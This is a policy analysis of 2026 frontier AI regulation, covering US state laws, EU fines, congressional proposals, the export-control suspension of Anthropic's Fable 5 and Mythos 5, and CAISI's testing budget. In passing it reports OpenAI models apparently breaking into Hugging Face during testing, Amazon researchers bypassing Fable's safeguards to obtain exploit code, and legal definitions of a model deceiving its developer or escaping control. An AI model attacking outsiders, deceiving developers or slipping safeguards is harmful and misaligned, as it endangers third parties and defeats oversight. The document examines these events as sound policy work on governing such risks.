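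Illinois went further by requiring an audit. The bill passed the state's House unanimously, and only five senators voted against it, according to the Daily Herald. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Legislators had made concessions to win this support. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that they delayed the effective date from 2027 to 2028 and added a clause barring private citizens from suing under the act. In the final law, the later date applies to the framework and the audit.

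Only the European and Californian laws could have led to a penalty by early December 2026, because New York's and Illinois's had not yet taken effect. The most public test of California's law, SB 53, was the July intrusion into Hugging Face, which the state said did not meet the law's reporting threshold.

### What the definitions leave out

That answer follows from how the state laws define a *critical safety incident*. The definition covers four kinds of episode: someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, resulting in death or injury; a developer loses control of a model, resulting in death or injury; a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm; or a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count. The break-in at Hugging Face injured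 nobody, so only the fourth kind could plausibly have applied. The developer is the first to judge whether an episode fits that description.

A draft that members of the US House published in June 2026 would have lowered the threshold for reporting incidents. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the draft's definition of an incident did not require actual harm. The draft would therefore have covered some incidents that state laws miss, but it left out deception of the developer, which state laws cover.

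*Catastrophic risk*, which the developers' safety frameworks are built around, has an even narrower definition. It covers only the risk that a model materially contributes, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight; or escape the control of its developer or user.

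A criminal could direct a model, step by step, as it breaks into a power grid's control system. Expert help counts only for the listed weapons, and hacking is not among them. The attack has a human overseer, the criminal, and the model never escapes his control. A developer could therefore comply with all three state laws without assessing the misuse that the hacking rule is supposed to prevent. Leading developers assess it voluntarily.

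A court might extend the definition a little. If the criminal types one sentence in the evening and the model works alone until morning, a prosecutor could argue that the criminal's oversight was not "meaningful". The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), at least in its May text, does not define that word or "substantially complied", the standard that an auditor has to apply. Companies and the Attorney General will not know what these terms require until a court rules on them.

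A more carefully drawn exception in the same text excludes risks from information that the public can already find, in much the same form, from a source other than a foundation model (the legal term for a general-purpose model). A developer therefore can't defend an unsafe release by pointing out that somebody else's model would have given the same answer.

Statutes use vague words partly so that they can last. If the legislature had written a precise hacking test into SB 53 in 2025, it would already need to replace that test. AEI calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Rapid change is a good reason to leave the choice of test open, but it does not justify excluding attacks directed by people from a definition of catastrophe.

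### What the developer still decides

A state framework law makes a company's promises legally binding. If a large developer publishes a framework and then ignores it, the Attorney General can sue, which nobody could do over a broken voluntary pledge. But the company writes the framework and can change it. Under the Illinois text, a developer that makes a material change has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop building models it could not control. That would probably have been lawful under such a rule, as long as the company published its reasons on its website.

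The rest of the information also comes from the developer, which assesses its own models, summarises the results and reports its own incidents. It may remove trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, but must describe the kind of material it removed and why. The Illinois text bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk but excuses those a developer made reasonably and in good faith. Employees who report dangers have legal protection from retaliation, and they may be the most likely source of information a company would prefer to hide.

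*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) defends this arrangement as a way to gather evidence. Legislators who act too early may entrench rules that do not work, and those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. Under SB 53, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and the state checks their claims. The paper concedes that California still needs to strengthen its means of assessment and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

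The Illinois audit addresses part of this problem. From 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor with no financial interest in the company, and cannot make the auditor's payment depend on the result. The auditor may see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. METR, which worked at Anthropic by invitation, had a much weaker position. But the developer can make the auditor read documents on its premises and forbid note-taking, and the public and the Attorney General receive a redacted report. The audit checks whether the developer complied with the act, so a developer with a weak framework can pass by following that framework.

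Finding auditors will be hard at first. Latham & Watkins expect few candidates to qualify, because financial auditors may know too little about AI safety and safety researchers may never have conducted a formal audit.

### What a violation costs

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion. At that rate, the company takes in $1 million, California's maximum penalty for one violation, about every eight minutes. It takes in $3 million, the penalty New York and Illinois can impose for a repeat violation, in about 23 minutes. Even a company that barely counts as large, with $500 million in annual revenue, takes in $1 million in less than 18 hours.

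The maximum European fine rises with a company's revenue. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate, a fine of 3% of annual revenue would be about $2 billion, or eleven days' revenue. California's Attorney General would have to prove about 2,000 separate violations to reach the same sum.

If a fine is small, complying may cost more than paying it. Suppose an honest audit costs $2 million and the penalty for skipping it is $1 million. A company that cares only about money will skip the audit even if it is certain to be caught. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes the Californian penalty as applying to each violation, so fines can add up. A company publicly found to have lied about safety could also lose customers and investors. Careless developers with few well-known customers have less to fear from publicity, though they most need deterring.

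Even the European fine may be too small to stop a race. In the example with two companies, a cautious company earned 10 and the fine had to exceed 3, or 30% of those earnings. If those earnings stand for revenue, the European maximum of 3% of revenue is only a tenth of what is needed. A power to block a release can deny a company the extra revenue it was racing for. This is the main reason to go beyond fines, as all three of the leading proposals in Congress do.

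Liability gives a company another reason to be careful, and damages can be much larger than a fine. But liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. A developer with $100 million in assets and no insurance risks the same $100 million whether its model causes $200 million or $20 billion in damage. A legislature can require insurance, though insurers would have to set premiums for attacks that have few precedents.

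### Suppliers outside the territory

A state law can reach well beyond the state. The Illinois act covers a developer that builds, deploys or operates a frontier model even partly in Illinois, and the EU's rules cover any provider that places a model on the European market, wherever it is based. A company could leave one small state to avoid the rules, but it would be unlikely to give up California or the whole EU. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three similar state laws already amount to a national standard, because developers offer their models in those states and everywhere else.

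The hacking rule depends on suppliers that are harder to reach. If a Chinese company such as Z.ai sold access to an unrestricted model in Illinois, the Attorney General could sue it but would struggle to collect the penalty from a firm with no property in the United States. Legislators can instead regulate intermediaries such as Apple, Google and the big cloud companies, which have offices and bank accounts that an American court can easily reach. This would not cover downloaded weights.

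### The proposals in Congress

In early June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. They turned its rules for frontier models into a bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), and introduced it on 23 July with four other members from both parties (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a LessWrong post, observes that seven weeks from draft to bill is fast for Congress on any subject. The later stages have been slower. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

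Trahan has since revised FRONTIER, and other members of Congress have put forward two stronger proposals. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December (Targeted News Service). Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and then a discussion draft. All three proposals would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The comparison below follows *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

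| Proposal | What a release requires | Who tests | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER, revised | No binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations | Revised by Trahan; Obernolte has not formally joined |
| MONITOR | Government approval, in effect a licence | Independent verification organisations | Introduced in the Senate |
| SAFE AI | Meeting safety standards set by the government | Government evaluators inside the companies | Discussion draft, with one Republican sponsor |

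MONITOR has the simplest requirement, which is that a developer needs permission to put a model on the market. SAFE AI intervenes earlier, since its evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally as well as before release. Earlier testing might help in cases like the July intrusion, because a rule that begins at release does not cover a model that attacks outsiders while its developer is still testing it.

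The SAFE AI draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hugging Face seems to be such a third party, since OpenAI's models acted against it without anyone at OpenAI intending it. A customer who deliberately uses a model to rob a bank is a harder case, because the customer intended the action. Whether the developer would be liable depends on how the final text defines "unintended", so this kind of liability may do more to prevent accidents than to keep hacking tools away from criminals.

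SAFE AI's most unusual clause, on the speed of development, goes much further than any state law. It would let CAISI, the centre in the Commerce Department that already tests models, make companies limit how fast capabilities grow or what goes into developing them. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

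The hacking rule could be one of SAFE AI's safety standards or a condition of approval under MONITOR. Under either, the regulator would let a company release a model only if it kept the model's strongest hacking abilities from unvetted customers. FRONTIER fits the rule less well because it has no binding standard. Its verifiers could still tell the government how dangerous a model was, but a developer would not have to vet its customers until the government used its power to block the model.

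Companies have been writing bills too. In October, Politico published a draft that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls the draft much weaker than FRONTIER and argues that it might even make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. Anthropic calls for regulation in its public essays, but for at least part of the year it apparently had a milder kind in mind. However, the draft was meant to win Republican votes, so it may not fully reflect what the company wants.

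On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bipartisan safety bill the following week. Around that time, John Thune, the Republican leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, were reportedly working on a bill, possibly the same one, that would override state laws. By 9 October it appeared to be a long way from a deal, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

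None of these proposals is law. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to introduce it again in a Congress with different members and different leaders in both chambers.

### One national rule or many state rules

A new federal law could replace the state laws, add to them or leave them alone. In July 2025, before any of the current bills, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order in which he directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered onerous, and called for legislation to preempt state AI laws. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so SB 53 still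 took effect three weeks later, and Illinois passed its law the following summer.

Each House version since then would override less state law. The June draft would have overridden certain state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* suggested that the draft could have displaced all three frontier laws, though it spared laws of "general applicability", such as ordinary rules on fraud. The July version of FRONTIER would have overridden only new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. None of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws. Rep. Sara Jacobs calls SAFE AI "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping,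 Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

One argument for a single national rule is that a developer trains one model and sells it in all fifty states, so the strictest state can end up deciding what people in the other forty-nine may buy, although they have no vote there. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) make this a constitutional argument in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*. They write that Congress should govern the national AI market and states should police harmful uses within their borders. They also argue that states that impose heavy costs on the rest of the country for small local benefits may be acting unlawfully, even if Congress has done nothing. Perault and Ramaswamy work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI.

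The Supreme Court has made it harder to challenge a state law over the costs it imposes outside the state. In 2023 it rejected a challenge to a California law against selling pork from tightly confined pigs, though most of the cost fell on farmers in other states. A court might treat software differently, but out-of-state costs alone will probably not be enough to strike down a state's AI law.

The practical argument for uniform rules is stronger. If complying with one state's law costs a company $50,000 a year, complying with fifty costs $2.5 million. Anthropic earns that in about 20 minutes, but it could ruin a small firm. Uniformity is especially useful for the hacking rule. A hospital chain with sites in thirty states should not need thirty approvals to use one security tool, and the federal government has intelligence about foreign attackers that a state agency lacks. Obernolte and Trahan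 defend their June draft in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) as a clear national framework that protects people and supports innovation.

Supporters of state rules answer that Congress has passed nothing to replace them. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) describes the June draft as the best federal framework for frontier safety proposed up to then, but argues that it would have done more harm than good as written because it preempted so much state law. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, told Roll Call that a national standard should protect "at least as much as it preempts".

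State laws also let legislators compare results. California gives a developer 15 days to report an incident, and New York will give it 72 hours. In a year or two, Congress will be able to see whether the shorter deadline produced earlier warnings or only hasty reports. The state laws are also fairly consistent so far. All three states use the same compute and revenue thresholds, so a developer can satisfy all three laws by reporting within 72 hours and having an audit. Complying with fifty different laws could become costly, but developers don't face that problem now.

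The Illinois act reduces duplication without preemption by letting a developer comply through a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has designated as substantially equivalent. Companies could follow a strong federal law alone, while the Illinois duties would remain if Congress passed a weak one. For disclosure and audits, this looks better than a federal ban on state rules. But Congress would do better to set a single national rule for vetting defenders, since different answers in different states would help nobody.

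### Slow laws and fast regulators

Between the announcement of Mythos Preview in April 2026 and Z.ai's release of a comparable model in August, Congress produced a discussion draft and a bill. The Senate was in recess until 14 September, as Irwin (2026) noted in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, while reports of further incidents continued.

Most laws take effect some time after they pass, which adds to the delay. SB 53 began about three months after Newsom signed it, but Illinois developers have 18 months before the first audits, and the EU could not fine providers of general-purpose models until two years after its Act entered into force. Most of SAFE AI's measures would also take 18 months to start, while the substitution lag for hacking is four to seven months. If the president signed it on 1 March 2027, a hacking ability that was new that day would probably be available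 for download between July and October 2027, about a year before those measures took effect in September 2028.

Some of this time is necessary, because a regulator has to hire people and companies need to know the rules before they can follow them. SAFE AI would also let the Commerce Secretary issue halting orders almost immediately in an emergency. That would help against a plainly dangerous model, but an emergency power is poorly suited to routine decisions about which security firms may use which tools.

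The best answer to slow legislation is to legislate once and delegate the details. Congress could forbid companies to give unvetted customers any model whose hacking ability exceeds a level set by a regulator. The regulator would also choose the test and decide how much effort the testers should make, and it could change all three as models improved. Congress would go through the long delay only once. If a new kind of attack appeared two years later, the regulator could add it to the test within weeks. The EU does this with its compute threshold, which the Commission can amend without a new act of parliament.

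A statute can also delegate to private firms. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verifiers, said of FRONTIER that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work" (quoted by Capitol Releases). He wants verifiers to compete and to be held accountable for real-world outcomes. Competition could make them faster and cheaper, but if developers choose their own verifier, they may choose the most lenient. The regulator would have to check the verifiers' work and remove those that do it badly.

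A regulator can also be too small for its job. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews one plan for a federal gate on new models and warns that the gate would be only as effective as CAISI's capacity allowed. Suppose five developers each release six models a year, and one team needs eight weeks to test each model properly. Testing all 30 would take 240 team-weeks, or about five teams working all year. If CAISI had only two teams, the backlog would grow by about 18 models a year, and the government would have to hold back harmless models or let dangerous ones through untested. The institute adds that, with roughly five leading laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors from nothing.

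Since the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright* in 2024, American judges have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. If a regulator relied on a general duty to keep AI "safe" to close a company's hacking service, the regulator would probably face a lawsuit and might lose. Congress would therefore have to say plainly that the regulator may restrict hacking abilities, decide who counts as a defender, and update its tests without a full rulemaking each time, which can easily take a year.

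## What executive agencies can do

In June 2026 the Commerce Department took two of the world's most capable models off the market in about a day, without a rulemaking. It used powers over exports that Congress had granted in 2018, long before anyone sold such models. Agencies often deal with AI by applying powers that predate it. This lets them move quickly, but they can't be sure that a court would uphold their actions.

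### The tools and their legal basis

| Tool | Legal basis | Who has to obey | Recent use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The president's authority over agencies, plus any statute the order relies on | Federal agencies, and companies only where a statute allows it | Orders on AI in October 2023 and June 2026 |
| Export control | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Anyone who exports a controlled American item | Licence requirement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
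| Pre-release testing | Agreements with developers | Only developers that agree | CAISI's work with five American companies |
| Emergency and defence powers | International Emergency Economic Powers Act; Defense Production Act | People and companies named or described in an order | Reports on large training runs under the 2023 order |
| Enforcement of existing law | Statutes on hacking, fraud, medicine, banking and so on | Anyone those statutes cover | Priority for AI-assisted hacking cases since June 2026 |

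An executive order mainly instructs the government. The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) could bind developers only because it drew on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president demand information from industry for national defence. Developers had to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 operations and share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, as the law firm Linklaters recounts, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it, and Congress did not vote on either decision.

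The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president who has declared an emergency block dealings in which foreigners have an interest. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the act as a basis for restricting a hosted model. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, a helpful precedent for such a restriction. But Congress exempted "informational materials" from the act, and a developer could argue that the exemption covers a model's answers.

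Agencies can also enforce existing laws. A medical regulator can demand evidence for a diagnostic program, and a bank supervisor can question a bank about the model that approves its loans. These agencies know their sectors far better than an AI company does, but none of them covers a hacking ability that threatens hospitals, banks and power companies. Prosecutors can pursue the hackers. The main federal law on computer crime punishes people who break in knowingly or intentionally, so it suits cases where a criminal uses a model as a tool but fits poorly when a developer's model breaks into another company during a test, as OpenAI's did in July.

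The government has purchasing power too, which the Pentagon used against Anthropic in a separate dispute.

### Voluntary review under the June order

Trump signed his own order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of hacking ability rather than a compute threshold. A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may choose those partners together with the government.

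Participation is voluntary for developers. Trump added that nothing in the section on reviews authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. But he left every agency's existing legal powers intact, including export control.

An earlier draft gave the government 90 days to review a model instead of 30, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The longer review could leave defenders much less time to prepare. Suppose a rival will publish a comparable model 20 weeks after the first one is ready, whatever the government does. Vetted defenders would have the first model for about 16 weeks before then if the review takes 30 days, but only about seven if it takes 90. The government can use the review period to protect its own systems, but other defenders, such as hospitals, can't use the model until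 they receive it.

In the same order, Trump told the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to issue binding directives on defending civilian federal systems, and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools. The agency can order other civilian agencies to install a patch, but it can only offer help to most hospitals. Trump also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where companies and the government could share newly found flaws and decide which to fix first.

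### How a rule about foreigners stopped everyone's access

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, one week after Trump signed the order. The two share an underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected defenders. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had told the government the release date several times and that nobody had objected.

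Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes the next few days. On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a way around the safeguards. At least five other companies also contacted the administration. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to the source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of an unspecified national security threat.

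Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. The Commerce Department now required a licence before any foreign national, in any country, could use either model. This included Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. By about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable.

The letter did not mention American users, but Anthropic had to stop serving them too because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A payment card doesn't show its owner's citizenship, and a company's account may serve both Canadians and Americans. Even a check that caught 99% of foreign users would have missed 10,000 in every million. The letter took effect immediately, so Anthropic could not build a better check first.

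With a few weeks' notice, the company could perhaps have restricted Mythos without an outage. Mythos users had already been vetted, and vetting can include a question about citizenship. A nationality rule is much harder to apply to a product that anyone can sign up for in a minute.

### The danger the government saw

Commerce gave no details of the threat in its letter. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon's researchers had used prompts that got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with other models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. All eight models it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

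If these results are right, the substitution lag for everything in Amazon's report was zero, and withdrawing Fable kept none of it from attackers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion. But Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and read the report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the government's response was far out of proportion and that the researchers had asked the sort of questions ordinary defenders ask.

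CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* reports that Amazon's findings convinced government officials that more serious bypasses were imminent. Fable contained the full Mythos model, and only its safeguards kept the strongest hacking capabilities from the public. Anthropic had said that no safeguards were likely to be perfect. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had dismissed the problem as isolated when it should have fixed it or paused access.

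In Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, an export lawyer sets out the case for acting first and settling the technical arguments later. A developer can restore a hosted model in a day, but nobody can undo an attack. If officials thought there was a 5% chance of a bypass that would cause $10 billion in damage, they could justify an outage costing up to $500 million. This is a good argument for suspending a model for a few days while experts test it. It weakens the longer they test without finding anything serious, and Fable stayed offline for about 18 days.

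### Is using a model an export?

Commerce used an *is-informed letter*, a private notice that a company needs a licence for something it could previously export without one. It had sent such letters fairly regularly to American makers of chips and chip-making equipment, according to Just Security. An agency can write one quickly because the letter applies to one company and needs no public rulemaking. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that this letter had not gone through an interagency review. He explained that these letters don't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications (S&P Global, 2026).

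Commerce gave two legal grounds for the restriction, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. Commerce applied the restriction to every foreigner, so even a nurse in Norway needed a licence. Mayer Brown calls that use of the regulation unprecedented.

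The bigger difficulty is whether a user receives an export at all. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a *deemed export* to that person's home country. A typical case is giving secret blueprints to a visiting engineer. But a Fable user receives only an answer, never the weights or the source code. BIS had said in three advisory opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of software in the cloud was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands. Congress was also considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give BIS power over remote access, which would probably be unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

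Commerce's best reply is that a user who collects enough of a model's answers may eventually acquire some of the technology itself through distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay responds that engineers can sometimes work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, yet the export rules do not treat giving a foreigner the finished program as a deemed export. It would be odd to treat the mere possibility of distillation more strictly.

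Under another theory, from the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, particular answers could be controlled technology if they contain the information needed to make a controlled item. This would avoid the argument over access, since the user plainly receives the answer. But Commerce had required a licence for the models themselves and had not named any controlled item that their answers would help to make.

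On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company that used Fable and had employees in Canada, sued to have the restriction struck down. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which left the main legal question unresolved for any other company that receives such a letter.

### What changed before the controls ended

Commerce restored access in stages. On 26 June it exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Albergotti and Smith (2026) reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* that more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies, could use the model again. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned to users worldwide the next day.

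The less restricted model therefore came back first. This makes sense when one considers the users as well as the models, because a vetted power company with Mythos may well be less dangerous than an anonymous customer trying to break Fable's safeguards. The hacking rule depends on the same judgement.

Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also wrongly blocked ordinary programming requests more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought the old safeguards were that strong, it is hard to see why officials needed to keep Fable offline for so long. Kessler told the committee that the government had made its own assessment of the risks and that CAISI does this kind of work for Commerce. He did not say what CAISI had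 concluded before the letter went out.

Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to models and their safeguards, lend technical staff to the testers, report serious bypasses quickly and set aside computing power for government research. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began drafting a common scale for the severity of a bypass. The draft criteria are how much ability the bypass adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. Amazon's technique would have scored low on at least the first criterion.

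Such a scale might have prevented much of the June dispute, because the two sides could have argued about a score. Instead, the government obtained commitments on testing that it had no clear power to demand. Four weeks after Trump disavowed mandatory approval, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

### OpenAI's voluntary delay

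OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 while Fable was offline. Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy, asked the company to give the new model only to partners that the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The company agreed and began a limited preview on 26 June.

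The limits on GPT-5.6's release were tighter than OpenAI had expected. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had to approve each customer, and that there were only about 20 at launch. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) reports that officials wanted to give American intelligence agencies time to identify threats before hostile governments and criminals could use the model.

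Approving customers one at a time can work for a small preview, but not for the thousands of defenders that OpenAI had planned to admit to its own cyber scheme. An office that could approve ten applicants a working day would take two days to approve 20 and about two years to approve 5,000, by which time anyone could download a better model.

OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, in contrast to the order Anthropic had received (Fortune, 2026). In its launch announcement, OpenAI said it was starting with a limited preview at the government's request and planned a general release in the coming weeks. It also said this kind of government process should not become the long-term default, because the process kept good tools from people who needed them, including defenders.

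A developer can legally refuse a review, but it has to expect a letter like Anthropic's. A request is hard to call wholly voluntary when the government has ordered a competitor's best models offline. A person familiar with the Fable episode had predicted to Axios that companies would not "screw with the White House". In July a member of Congress asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in the June order.

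### The framework that nobody could photograph

Trump's order gave agencies 60 days to work out the details of the voluntary reviews. They finished by the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), but the White House would not reveal the framework's contents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials presented the final version to invited companies and did not let them scan or photograph it. Forlini (2026) reported that day in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that Microsoft was also invited.

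The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026). Some of its contents leaked, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on the day of the meeting, reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but defines neither phrase clearly. During the 30 days of review, the models would be kept in high-security environments, with restricted employee access and detailed access logs. Officials from several agencies would take part, with no single office in charge.

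A month later, companies were still working largely from memory. In September an industry source summed up the definition for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) as "you know what I mean". Companies were also still unsure how to approach the government and who would examine their models.

Secrecy has some justification. If the government published its hacking test, a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold, and a foreign intelligence service could learn which attacks U.S. officials fear most. Trump's order therefore classified the test and allowed officials to share the threshold only where appropriate. But the framework was not classified, and most of what companies wanted to know was routine, such as an office's address, a timetable and the rules for handling a model. Publishing those details would not help an attacker. When Axios asked about the secrecy, an official replied that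 the government need not broadcast something just because it is unclassified.

Large developers gain from this arrangement because they could suggest changes to the draft, have met the officials, and can plan a launch around the review. A small developer with an unexpectedly strong model might not know to ask for a review. Semafor reports industry fears that firms outside the briefings would stay out of the reviews because they knew too little about them. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was making a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

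The disadvantage may be small for most start-ups, because companies with less advanced models will probably not need a review. It could be larger for security firms that want early access, because the government helps choose the trusted partners and firms can't easily apply when the criteria are secret.

CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the White House still had not released the framework on 10 September. Later that month, the administration stayed with self-regulation in its accord with AI companies, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The bills that would make reviews compulsory had not passed by early December.

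Even full participation would leave gaps. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to public release, and a review at that stage would usually be too late to catch an incident like the July intrusion into Hugging Face. The framework also had no process for reporting such incidents publicly.

### What the testing institutes can examine

Someone in government has to be able to judge whether a bypass is serious. In the United States much of this work falls to CAISI, which began as the US AI Safety Institute under Biden. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced its current name and a new emphasis on innovation in 2025. CAISI has continued testing since then, and by May 2026 it had agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI as well as renegotiated ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing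 as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

CAISI's budget is very small for this job. Congress gave it $10 million out of the $1.85 billion for its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, according to U.S. House members' *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). The think tank IFP also counts a share of a government loan, which brings its total to about $15 million for the 2026 fiscal year. IFP estimates that even a limited centre that runs basic evaluations and writes baseline standards would need $26 million a year.

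Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, thinks CAISI probably needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told Obernolte in January that the centre could use more resources (FedScoop, 2026).

CAISI would need five teams to test 30 new models a year. With eight people in each team at $300,000 a person, salaries would come to $12 million, leaving $3 million of its $15 million for computing, offices and all its other work. BIS had $122 million for enforcing restrictions and was asking for $301 million, far more than CAISI had for finding out which models needed restricting.

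Developers make up some of the shortfall. Anthropic promised staff and computing power for government tests, and it provides the models and much of the information about how they work. CAISI could not easily match this from its own budget. But a company that supplies the model, the computers and some of the experts has much influence over what the testers see. Unlike developers, CAISI can compare confidential tests of several companies' models.

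The UK set up its institute, AISI, in 2023 as a taskforce with £100 million in initial funding, many times CAISI's yearly appropriation. AISI, the US government and private testers all helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, and none found a method that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities. Neither AISI nor CAISI has the power to order a developer to hand over a model or delay a release.

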